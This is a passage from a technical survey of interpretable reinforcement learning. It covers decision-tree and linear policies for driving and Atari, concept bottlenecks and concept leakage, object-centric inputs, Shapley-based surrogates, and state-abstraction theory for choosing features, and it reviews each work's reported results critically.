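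*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), which choose among several formulas because no single one can handle every traffic situation. Each test in the tree uses one feature, and each leaf holds a linear rule for the steering or acceleration, which the designer can limit to one, two or three features. A reader can follow both how the tree chooses a rule and how the rule sets the control. Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator also switches between linear rules, but it uses an unreadable network to choose between them.

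ICCTs learn directly from reward instead of imitating a teacher. Gradient-based training needs smooth functions, and a yes/no test is not smooth. During training, each test keeps a weight for every feature. It uses the feature with the largest weight to give a yes or no answer, but the weights are updated using the gradient of a smooth version of the test. An earlier approach trained a smooth tree and converted it to yes/no tests only at the end. In a lane-keeping task, that conversion reduced one tree's score from 470 to about -39,800.

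Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on four driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane using 12 inputs, including lateral position, heading, turning rate and lane information. In the other three, it controls one car among 13 or 21 simulated human drivers, with the goal of keeping traffic flowing at a set speed. Its inputs are the position and speed of every car. The table gives average scores, with the number of parameters in brackets. The trees have 16 leaves with two features for each action.

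| Task | ICCT | Largest network | Better of two smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) | 474.7 (127) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) | 121.8 (709) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,011.9 (83,458) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
| Figure-8 | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,104.3 (73,473) | 1,077.7 (1,021) |

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs beat networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. Both figures come from the multi-lane ring, but from different comparisons. The 33% matches the gain over the average of the three networks, one of which did very badly. The gain over the best network is about 3%. The parameter reduction is relative to the largest network, and the best network had only 12 to 23 times as many parameters as the trees.

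The trees therefore performed about as well as the networks in these tasks, and the main reason to prefer them is that people can read them. Size alone doesn't make a policy readable. In lane keeping, a network with 127 parameters scored slightly higher than the tree with 125, but its parameters combine every input several times over. Distillation also remained competitive. An ordinary 16-leaf tree with a fixed action in each leaf, trained with DAgger, had the best Figure-8 score, at 1,113.8.

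The tree that Paleja and colleagues explain in detail comes from LunarLander. One path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above -0.07, and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. The leaf then sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. Each input is a physical quantity that is meaningful by itself.

The driving features are harder to interpret. Paleja and colleagues demonstrated a Figure-8 tree that controlled one of 14 small robot cars while a screen highlighted the path through the tree at each moment. The screen labels gave the speed and position of each numbered car. A test on the position of car 5 shows whether that car has passed some point on the track, but a driver needs to know how close it is. That distance is the difference between two positions, which no single-feature test can compute, although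 a leaf with two features could. The demonstration showed that the policy could run on physical robots and that viewers could trace its decisions as it drove, but it did not measure whether viewers understood those decisions.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, includes better inputs for this purpose. It simulates a four-lane stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. The policy's 19 inputs are its own progress, speed and lane, and the distance and speed of the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane. The gaps are given directly, and a leaf can compute the closing speed by subtracting one speed from another.

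A tree with four leaves, two features per action and 49 parameters had the highest average return over ten test drives (911, against 907 for the best network) and made no unsafe lane changes. A four-leaf tree with one feature per action was easier to read, but it made 30 unsafe lane changes, more than any of the networks. The second feature may have mattered because a safe lane change depends on both the size of a gap and how fast it is closing.

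### A linear controller on unnamed numbers

All of these policies started with measured quantities. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) kept the policy just as simple but used neural networks to produce its inputs. Its agent played CarRacing, driving a car around randomly generated tracks using images from above. One network compressed each image into a code of 32 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next code, and its hidden state provided another 256 numbers. The controller was a linear rule from these 288 numbers to steering, acceleration and braking, with 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters.

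With only the image code, the linear controller scored an average of 632 points over 100 tracks, with a standard deviation of 251. The car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding the memory state raised the average to 906, above the 900 points required to solve the task, and reduced the standard deviation to 21. Adding a hidden layer to the image-only controller, which made it nonlinear, raised its score only to 788. The missing information therefore limited the controller more than its linear form did. A memory trained to predict the next frame has to retain some information about motion, which a single frame lacks.

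A controller with 867 parameters is small for an image-based policy, but none of its 288 inputs has a name. A reader can tell what the NDPS program's weight of 49.98 does because it applies to the change in the car's offset, whereas a weight on the 49th number in the memory state has no such interpretation. Retraining the memory network could also change what that number represents.

### Maps and lane lines from inside a network

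Another option is to train the network to produce a picture that people can read. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) does this in CARLA, a city-driving simulator with camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). A network compresses the sensor history into an embedding. The policy chooses its action from that embedding, and a separate decoder turns the same embedding into a map seen from above. The map shows the drivable area, the lane markings, the planned route, the agent's own car and the other vehicles. Training requires correct maps as examples, but the trained system draws them from sensor data alone.

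Over 10,000 frames, the decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues consider this highly accurate, but the average is a poor measure of accuracy on small objects. If a car covers 20 of the map's 4,096 pixels, omitting it adds at most 20 / 4,096, or about 0.005, to the error.

The maps were more informative when the agent crashed. In one collision at a junction, the other vehicle was missing from the map. In another, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed it entirely in its own lane. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because nearly all the vehicles in training had stayed in their lanes. Perception was the likely cause of both crashes, and knowing this helps an engineer decide what to fix.

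However, the policy acts on the embedding and never receives the map, so the map is a by-product and not a concept bottleneck. The embedding may contain information that the map leaves out, and the policy may ignore things that the map shows correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the maps show how the system represents its surroundings but not how it makes decisions. Their agent also drove far better than standard algorithms when they trained it without maps, so its performance did not depend on a readable output.

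Attention maps start from the policy's actions instead. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to cover as much of the image as possible without changing what an existing policy does. In Duckietown, a simulator for small self-driving cars, the network left uncovered mainly the white line at the edge of the road and the yellow dashed line in the middle. When the researchers made it cover more, the inner sides of the lines stayed visible longest, and nearby stretches stayed visible longer than distant ones.

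The result is reassuring because one would use these lines to measure the lateral offset and heading error. But the mask, like the saliency maps of Atari agents, does not show that the policy computes either quantity. On nine of ten maps, the policy earned more reward when it received the masked image than when it received the full one, which is better evidence that the rest of the image was mostly a distraction.

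The masks were also a clue to why the policy failed on unfamiliar roads. It had trained on a map with a plain background, and at a left turn beside grass and a lake, the highlight moved from the white line to the scenery and the car got stuck. A policy whose only inputs were offset, heading error and curvature could not have made this mistake, but the system measuring those inputs might have.

### Racing without track geometry

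The strongest evidence against hand-chosen geometry comes from racing. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that receives a 64-by-64 image from the front of the car and measurements of the car's motion and controls. The agent has a recurrent memory but no map, lateral offset or list of opponents. It consistently won after starting last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. On three tracks, its winning margins matched or exceeded those of a human world champion in most races, though on one track it spent more time in contact with other cars.

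"Champion-level" here means that the agent beat the same computer drivers by as much as the champion did. The two did not race each other, and the champion drove three races per track while the agent drove hundreds. Lee and colleagues also compared their agent with a retrained version of GT Sophy, an earlier agent that does receive the track's geometry and its opponents' positions. The image-based agent did better on a narrow street circuit in Tokyo and equally well at Spa. GT Sophy represents each opponent as a point with a position, velocity and acceleration, which leaves out the direction the car is facing. Lee and colleagues think this made it worse at judging narrow gaps, which an image shows directly.

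Geometry still played a large part in training. The agent learned with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates Q-values and is used only in training. The critic received 177 points along the edges of the track, covering about the next six seconds of driving, and the motion of up to 14 nearby cars. When Lee and colleagues gave the critic only what the agent could observe, the resulting agents failed to finish first in most tests.

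The evidence only partly shows what the agent uses in place of geometry. Lee and colleagues calculated how much each pixel contributed to the agent's actions. On straights, the important pixels were often on the treeline, the skyline and the point where the road vanishes, and only occasionally on lane markings. Near other cars, they were on the lower bodywork and the shadows. A driver can recognize from the treeline which bend comes next, but only on a familiar track. The agents raced on the tracks they had trained on, in fixed weather and with one type of car per track, so these results do not show whether they could do what the NDPS program did on four new tracks.

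Chen and colleagues argue more broadly against hand-designed features, saying that designers have to rework them for each new situation and that too many human rules make a car overcautious. Any fixed list of features also leaves things out. Offset, heading error, curvature, gap and closing speed have the same values whether the lane ahead is clear or has a ladder lying across it. If roadworks shift traffic onto the opposite side of the road, a perfectly measured offset from the usual lane centre may still lead the car into the barriers.

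An image at least contains the ladder and the barriers, but a policy has to learn to respond to them. Chen and colleagues' own agent had a camera and lidar but still hit the vehicle that was partly in its lane.

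## Getting features from images, with and without names

A driving policy that steers by lateral offset and heading error needs something to measure them, and a camera supplies only pixels. Most of the object-based Atari policies avoided this problem by reading positions from the game's memory, which a robot or a car cannot do. A neural network usually has to turn the image into features instead. The methods for training that network differ in what people have to supply, what the policy receives, and what tends to go wrong:

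| Method | People supply | The policy receives | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | A list of concepts and many labelled frames | Named concepts | Labels cost too much, or predictions carry hidden information |
| Labels from a vision-language model | A list of concepts and instructions | Named concepts | The model makes the same mistake in many frames |
| Distillation through concepts | A trained teacher and a set of concepts | Named concepts | The concepts cannot reproduce the teacher's choices |
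| Object discovery | Frames, object counts and some filtering | Positions and classes | Objects go missing or get the wrong class |
| Object masks | An object detector | An image without its background | The mask hides terrain, and the policy stays unreadable |
| Embedding | Nothing beyond ordinary training | Unnamed numbers | Nobody knows what the numbers mean |

### The price of concept labels

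The most direct method is to choose the concepts, label their values in some frames, and train a network to predict those values from the image. The policy receives only the predictions, which makes this a concept bottleneck.

For an ordinary image classifier, people label a fixed set of pictures once. A reinforcement learning agent keeps producing new pictures, and as it improves, it reaches situations it never saw early in training. Earlier methods so assumed that correct labels would be available throughout training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of labels this requires at 1 to 15 million per task, while its own method needs 300 to 5,000. At five seconds per label, 5,000 labels take about 7 hours, while 15 million would take about 2.4 years of nonstop work.

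LICORICE reduces the number of labels needed in three ways. It alternates between training the policy and collecting labels, so the labelled frames include situations that the current policy reaches, much as DAgger does for actions. It avoids frames that closely resemble one another, since a predictor learns little more from ten successive frames of Pong than from one. It also trains several predictors and requests labels where they disagree, because they probably already handle a frame well if they all agree on it.

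Ye and colleagues found that 500 labels or fewer were enough in three simpler tasks, and 5,000 or fewer in Boxing and Pong, with no loss of performance in any of the five. But the labels came from the games' code or memory, so they contained no mistakes. A person who labels thousands of frames will make some, and some concepts are hard to judge by eye, such as the ball's velocity to the nearest pixel per frame.

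A practical advantage of named predictions is that a person can correct them when they are wrong. If the predictor reports that an open door is locked, someone can change that value before the policy acts on it. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with teams of agents that were trained in simulation and performed worse in the real world. Supplying correct concept values recovered part of the lost performance. The rest of the loss presumably had causes other than mispredicted concepts.

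A *vision-language model*, a network that answers questions about images, could do the labelling instead. Ye and colleagues tried GPT-4o, whose labels worked well in some tasks and poorly in others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are much stronger, so its failures don't show the limits of the method. But even a perfect model would be slow to run at every step. At one second per frame, 10 million frames would take 116 days. It makes more sense to have the model label a few thousand frames and train a small, fast predictor on them. Methods like LICORICE, which reduce the number of labels needed, are useful here too.

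The small predictor will copy the larger model's mistakes. If a person checks 200 frames and finds 10 wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. The person should also look at where the errors occur, because even a 5% error rate may be too high if all ten are in frames where the ball is about to reach the paddle.

### Missing concepts and leakage

Labels cover only the concepts someone thought of. One way to test whether these are enough is to compare the resulting policy with a teacher, a neural network that already plays well. This requires both concepts and distillation, which *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) combines. Getting an action from the teacher for every frame takes almost no effort, but the actions don't come labeled with the concepts behind them.

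Suppose the teacher in Pong moves up in 70% of the frames that share one set of concept values and down in the other 30%. A surrogate that receives only those concepts has to treat all these frames alike, so it can agree with the teacher in at most 70% of them, no matter how large its tree is. The missing information might be the ball's direction, or it might be something irrelevant that the teacher happens to react to.

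When the concepts are insufficient, training can also encode the missing information in the concept values. Suppose the policy receives one concept, "ball above paddle", as a number between 0 and 1, and the best action also depends on whether the ball is rising. If the predictor and the policy are trained together, the predictor may output 0.95 when the ball is above the paddle and rising, and 0.70 when it is above and falling. Both numbers count as "yes", so the predictor's accuracy is still perfect. A tree can then test the ball's direction by checking whether "ball above paddle" exceeds 0.8, but a reader would think it was checking how certain the predictor is.

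This is *concept leakage*, in which a predicted concept carries information that its name does not convey. The tree is as short as before and every input has a name, but one name is misleading.

There are several ways to test for it:

- Round the predictions to 0 and 1. If the return falls, the policy was using the decimals. They may have expressed honest uncertainty, for instance about a ball that is partly hidden, so this test alone does not settle the matter.
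- Replace the predictions with the correct values. This should help a policy that uses the concepts as named. If it does worse with correct values, it was probably reading something else from the predictions.
- Train a small model, called a *probe*, to recover the ball's direction from the predicted concepts, and train another to recover it from the correct ones. If the first does better, the predictions contain extra information.

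The comparison in the last test is essential because concepts can be related in the game itself. In Pong, for example, the opponent follows the ball so closely that a probe could recover the ball's height from a perfect measurement of the opponent's position, even without leakage.

Rounding does not remove all leakage. A predictor that is right 95% of the time can still leak information through the other 5% if its mistakes occur mostly in states that call for one action. Training the predictor only on labels, never on reward, removes the incentive to encode such signals. Some information may still leak by accident, for example if the predictor is less certain about fast balls.

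### Discovering objects without labels

Object discovery is meant to work without any labels. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built SCoBots that get their object lists from components trained on unlabelled frames instead of from OCAtari.

Grandien and colleagues detect objects with SPACE, which learns to compress an image and redraw it from a background and separate objects, each with a location and a code for its appearance. They added two training goals. One uses motion to correct the locations, since pixels that move together probably belong to one object. The other makes an object's appearance code similar from one frame to the next. A standard clustering method then groups the codes into classes, and a tracker matches objects between frames.

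The motion data came from a simplified version of optical flow. Grandien and colleagues built a picture of the background from 100 frames and counted whatever differed from it as moving. This works in games where the background stays still, but in video from a car's camera, the whole scene moves whenever the car does. Grandien and colleagues say it is uncertain whether useful motion data can be extracted from scenes more complex than Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* adds that motion-based methods may struggle with objects that stand still, which would include parked cars.

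The detector also needs training images that show every kind of object. Grandien and colleagues recorded theirs with an agent that acted at random, which is enough for Pong. If some objects appear only late in a game, someone has to train a capable agent first to collect images of them.

Nobody labelled any frames, but people still limited detection to areas where relevant objects can move, which excluded scores and timers. They also specified how many objects of each class the policy could receive. The system discards detections beyond that number and fills any empty slots with zeros, which a policy could mistake for measurements.

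The policy was a neural network trained with PPO, and a second method extracted if-then rules from it. The table shows average scores over five games for the configuration that gave the best rule set from discovered objects. In Pong, that configuration used a feature set that a person had pruned, and in Boxing it used all the features.

| Policy and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
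| Neural network, correct objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Neural network, discovered objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, correct objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, discovered objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Deep network on images | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, using discovered objects lowered the agent's score only slightly in the best of four configurations. The rule sets from the other three all had negative scores, so they lost on average. In Boxing, detection errors lowered the neural network's score by 28 points, and extracting rules lowered the score by another 13.

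A good detection score did not guarantee a good policy. The Boxing detector had a higher F-score than the Pong detector, which often missed the ball. Perhaps a boxer needs exact distances to land a punch, while a paddle 15 pixels tall can tolerate an error.

The detector did worse on Skiing, where it labelled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a policy for this game, partly because they expected these errors to confuse any policy and partly because Skiing's reward is hard to learn from. The detector also does not extract orientation, which a policy needs to control the skier.

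Although the inputs had clear meanings, the rules were hard to read. The policy was no longer short, because it had many rules with long conditions. Several rules recommending different actions could also apply at once, in which case the policy took the action that most of them recommended.

### Removing the background

Another option is to find the objects but leave them in the image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* introduces OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which blanks out everything outside the objects' bounding boxes and gives the result to an ordinary convolutional network. The detector only has to locate each object. The network can learn from the remaining pixels whether colour or orientation matters, so nobody has to decide that in advance.

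The experiments compared four kinds of mask with ordinary grey frames and with a list of object properties. All the agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, and all reached the maximum of 21 points in ordinary Pong. The next table gives their scores against the "lazy enemy", the opponent that stands still after returning the ball, and in normal Ms. Pac-Man:

| Input | What it contains | Pong, lazy enemy | Ms. Pac-Man |
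|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | The whole screen in grey | -4.4 | 3,174 |
| Object masks | Each object as it looks | 20.0 | 5,880 |
| Binary masks | A white box for each object | 11.3 | 4,833 |
| Class masks | A box whose shade shows the object's class | 8.3 | 4,549 |
| Planes | A separate set of boxes for each class | 12.4 | 7,188 |
| Object list | Positions and other properties as numbers | -21.0 | – |

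The agent with the object list lost every point against the lazy enemy, although its inputs were the only ones in the table with names. The researchers explain that a convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods, so it can easily learn how the ball relates to the paddle, because the two are side by side when the ball bounces. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. The exact scores are less certain, because each input had three training runs and results for the binary masks ranged from -2 to 20.

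A masked agent is safer in one respect, because its designer knows it cannot react to the background. But its policy is still a deep network, so it is no easier to read.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks removed the maze walls, but the masked agents scored more than the agent that could see the walls. They had presumably learned where the walls are, since the game repeats the same few mazes. Memorising a layout can fail when the layout changes, as it did in River Raid. There the masks hid the river, and all the agents scored about 8,000 in the normal game. When the experimenters changed the course of the river, the agent with ordinary frames still scored 6,689, while the masked agents, which had memorised the position of the unseen riverbanks, fell to between 2,705 and 2,932.

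The masks came from OCAtari, so the results apply to nearly perfect detection. If a detector missed the ball, the ball would be missing from the masked image.

### Sixteen numbers without names

A deep network already computes a compact set of numbers describing each image, without labels or a detector. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, use 16 such numbers to explain agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Their method extends SILVER, an earlier system for tasks with two actions, and is the direct predecessor of ReShap.

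It first uses *Shapley values*, from game theory, to calculate how much each of the 16 numbers contributes to a decision. Suppose a policy's output is 0 with no features, 6 with only feature A, 2 with only feature B, and 10 with both. Adding A raises the output by 6 if it comes first and by 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. For B, the increases are 2 and 4, which gives 3. The two values add up to the full output of 10.

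Each state thus has 16 Shapley values. The method sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, and for every pair of clusters it picks the state closest to halfway between them. These states are meant to mark the boundaries between actions. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, so it has 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 boundary states, and Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 boundary states. The original SILVER inferred each state's action from its position among the clusters, which becomes ambiguous with more than two actions. Qian and Zhao instead use the trained network to get each state's action, then fit a tree or a regression to the results.

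One path in the resulting Ms. Pac-Man tree reads:

- Feature 12 is at most 14173.283
- Feature 4 is at most 2304.729
- Feature 2 is at most 6694.608
- Therefore, take action 7

A person can trace this path, as participants in both teams' studies had to, without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The three decimal places also imply more precision than 36 examples can support.

The tree nevertheless scored slightly higher than the PPO agent it came from. In Road Runner, another tree chose the same action as its DQN teacher in only 54.7% of states and still outperformed it.

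Qian and colleagues dropped the boundary states in ReShap. They record 1,000 episodes of the teacher's play and fit the surrogate to every state and action in them. They now use Shapley values only to describe which features matter. With the same game (Ms. Pac-Man), training algorithm (PPO) and number of features, the first test in the tree changed from "Feature 12 is at most 14173.283" to "F13 is at most 0.81". If velocity were an input, we could compare how the two trees use it, but feature 12 of one network need not correspond to feature 12 of another.

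The next table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's:

| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | -258.1 |
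| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | -598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | -1,471.0 |

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they were useless as teachers. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so any surrogate could copy it perfectly. The LunarLander percentages need care because the A2C and DQN teachers were weaker than the PPO teacher, and a policy that doubles a weak teacher's return may still not fly well.

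### Why linear regression failed

Linear and logistic regression both use weighted sums of the same features, but linear regression did far worse, partly because the two methods predict different things. Logistic regression, like the MountainCar rule, computes a score for each action and picks the highest. Qian and colleagues' linear regression computes a single number and rounds it to the nearest action number.

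In LunarLander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. This order is arbitrary, but linear regression treats it as a scale. If the correct action is to fire the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, linear regression predicts the average, 2, and the craft fires its main engine. Renumbering the actions would change the policy produced by linear regression, but not the one produced by logistic regression.

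The printed formula for the PPO agent shows how badly this can fail. In one example state, the craft is descending at a vertical velocity of -0.170, the formula gives 2.02, and the main engine fires to slow the descent. Vertical velocity has a weight of -2.69, so if the craft were falling at -0.6 with everything else unchanged, the result would rise by 2.69 × 0.43, or about 1.16, to 3.18. The faster fall would therefore make the craft stop braking and fire its right engine.

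A reader can find this fault because LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities. Vertical velocity was the most important input by Shapley value in all three LunarLander agents, which makes sense for a landing. For the Atari agents, the same analysis shows only that a certain numbered feature matters. But the regression did not make sense even with clear inputs, because its output was not a meaningful quantity.

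The Road Runner results are poor evidence against linear policies. With 18 actions, linear regression lost essentially all the return, while logistic regression kept 90.5% of it in one case and 107.0% in the other. The logistic regression rule was linear in 16 features that a neural network had extracted from the image. The results don't show whether a rule that is linear in the pixels would work, and the 16 features are still as hard to interpret as before.

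### When networks form nameable features

Training can produce nameable features without anyone asking for them. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found some in an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Parts of the agent's network responded to coins, enemies, and obstacles such as buzzsaws. When the researchers edited the network to blind it to one kind of hazard, the agent failed more often because of that hazard. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows that the feature did what its name implies.

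They then trained agents on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, and people judged more of their features to be interpretable. This led to the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training situations are diverse enough at that level.

The reasoning is plausible. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise what to do beside a particular rock. Across 100,000 levels, memorising the rock doesn't help, but buzzsaws are still dangerous. The reasoning also fits a case where training lacked variety. Danesh and colleagues found that Atari policies trained without randomness could play from a fixed list of moves, so those networks had little need to represent a ball or an enemy. Still, the direct evidence is a trend in one game, which is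 weak support for a claim as strong as "only if".

More recent results suggest that the training algorithm, as well as the diversity of the training game, affects which features a network forms. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on the same version of Breakout, and only two of the four agents depended heavily on the colour of the bricks. The game was equally diverse for all four, so diversity cannot explain the difference.

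*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for naming individual neurons in trained networks. The method combines simple yes/no concepts with logical operations such as "and" and "or", then checks which combination best matches a neuron's activity. The paper reports meaningful matches in tasks with continuous control and tasks with discrete actions. The method can name a feature that nobody planned, as long as the feature can be built from the simple concepts.

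With 20 concepts, each of which may be negated, there are 1,520 ways to join two different ones with "and" or "or". Some of these will match a neuron fairly well by chance, so a proposed name needs a test on new situations, and preferably an edit like the one in CoinRun.

Individual numbers would be especially hard to name in the Ms. Pac-Man agents of Qian and colleagues, whose network has only 16 of them. The positions of the player and four ghosts take up 10, and whether each ghost is edible takes another 4, which leaves 2 for well over a hundred pellets. To keep track of all this, the network has to mix several things in each number. The game also has few mazes, so it provides little of the variety that the diversity hypothesis requires.

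## Choosing the features a task needs

Designers can often measure far more features than anyone wants to read. For Seaquest, INTERPRETER had 1,431 candidate coordinate differences. Leaving features out makes a policy shorter, but it also makes different situations look the same to the agent. For example, a Pong agent without a velocity feature cannot distinguish a rising ball from a falling one. The designer therefore has to decide which situations the agent can safely treat as the same.

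### When states can share a description

An abstraction maps each state to a short description and merges all the states that share it. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman compared what different methods require merged states to have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five requirements, which run from strictest to loosest:

- the same rewards, and the same chances of reaching each merged state
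- the same Q-values under every policy
- the same Q-values under the best policy
- the same best action, with the same value
- the same best action

Meeting only the last requirement can fail during learning, even though a policy only has to pick the best action. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room with a chest worth 10 points. The right path has a coin worth 1 point on it and leads to a room with a chest worth 2. In either room, the robot can open the chest or leave with nothing, so opening it is best. The feature "in a room" merges the two rooms and preserves the best action.

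With this feature, the robot could follow the rule "go left at the fork and open the chest in a room", which earns 10 points. An agent that learns Q-values from the merged states won't find that rule. It learns a single value for being in a room, somewhere between 2 and 10, and uses it for both paths. If the value is 6, going left appears to be worth 6, and going right appears to be worth 6 + 1 = 7. Whatever the value is, going right appears better by one point, so the agent goes right and earns 3.

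Walsh and colleagues report the general result that planning with merged states leads to an optimal policy under the first four requirements, but not always under the fifth. They add that methods that search for a policy directly may still work. Distillation should also avoid the problem, because the teacher already goes left at the fork and the surrogate only has to copy it. A policy learned from reward may therefore need more features than the same policy copied from a teacher.

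Preserving every Q-value has the opposite drawback: it can keep features that no decision depends on. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can advance the colour or the counter by taking a penalty, which for the colour depends on its current value. Their method kept X, Y and colour to preserve the Q-values, X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action. A good agent never advances the colour, so the colour affects only the penalty for a mistake, and someone predicting the agent's next move can ignore it.

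### Decision-Relevant Selection

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang use this theory to choose concepts automatically. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), takes a bank of yes/no concepts and a limit k from the designer, and picks at most k of the concepts. A concept is decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions.

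To measure how much a confusion matters, DRS uses the *Q-distance* between two states:

D(s, s′) = the maximum over all actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

In the fork example, opening the chest is worth 10 in one room and 2 in the other, and leaving is worth 0 in both, so the Q-distance between the rooms is 8. The *abstraction error*, ε, of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the concepts do not distinguish.

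Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Any action earns 1 in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. With a discount of 0.9, staying in state 1 or 3 forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 2 or 4, the agent first has to move, which earns nothing and delays the 10 by one step, so the return is 9. The Q-values are as follows:

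| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the policy may use only one of two concepts, "the state's number is even" or "the state's number is divisible by 3". The parity concept merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The merged states have identical Q-values, so ε = 0. The policy "stay if odd, move right if even" is optimal, and its average return over the four starting states is (10 + 9 + 10 + 9) / 4 = 9.5.

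The other concept singles out state 3 and merges states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in states 2 and 4, so ε = 1.9. The agent does best by staying in state 3 and moving right everywhere else. It earns 10 from state 3, 9 from state 2, 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 from state 1 and 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 from state 4, for an average of about 9.1. The agent loses return because it leaves state 1, where it should have stayed.

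With a larger bank, DRS solves an optimisation problem. It looks at pairs of states and minimises the total Q-distance of the pairs that the chosen concepts don't separate. Besides the limit of k concepts, there are two conditions:

- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance is separated too.
- The concepts must separate at least a share ρ of the pairs whose best actions differ.

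In the loop, four of the six pairs have different best actions. Parity separates all four and leaves a total Q-distance of 0. "Divisible by 3" separates only two of them and leaves a total of 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8. If ρ were 0.75, DRS could not choose "divisible by 3".

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But in practice, agents visit few of the possible combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues found only 1,951 different combinations of 228 concepts over 200,000 steps of Pong, and selecting the concepts took less than ten minutes.

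### Allowing for mistaken concepts

A network that predicts concepts from images sometimes makes two different states look alike. Suppose each prediction is correct with probability δ and errors are independent. Two states that differ in a concept then get different predictions if both predictions are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

δ² + (1 − δ)².

This is 0.905 for a predictor with 95% accuracy and 0.745 for one with 85%. If two concepts, each predicted with 85% accuracy, separate the same two states, the chance that at least one of the predictors separates them rises to 1 − 0.255², or about 0.935. The noisy version of the method, DRS-log, uses these probabilities, so it may choose two concepts that separate the same states, whereas the basic version would treat the second as redundant.

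Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because "velocity above 1" and "velocity above 2" depend on the same measurement and will often be wrong together. Raman and colleagues also prove that if the errors occur in the worst possible states, no selection method can guarantee a low abstraction error, even with nearly perfect predictors.

### A guarantee that can be empty

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose by merging similar states. If the Q-values of merged states are within ε of each other, the loss is at most

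2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. Raman and colleagues apply this limit to concepts.

With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent's estimates may be off by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, because the error from merging can recur at every later step. The agent might rate a bad action 10 too high and the best one 10 too low, and so lose 20 by a single choice. If it makes such a choice at every step, the total loss can reach 20 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,000.

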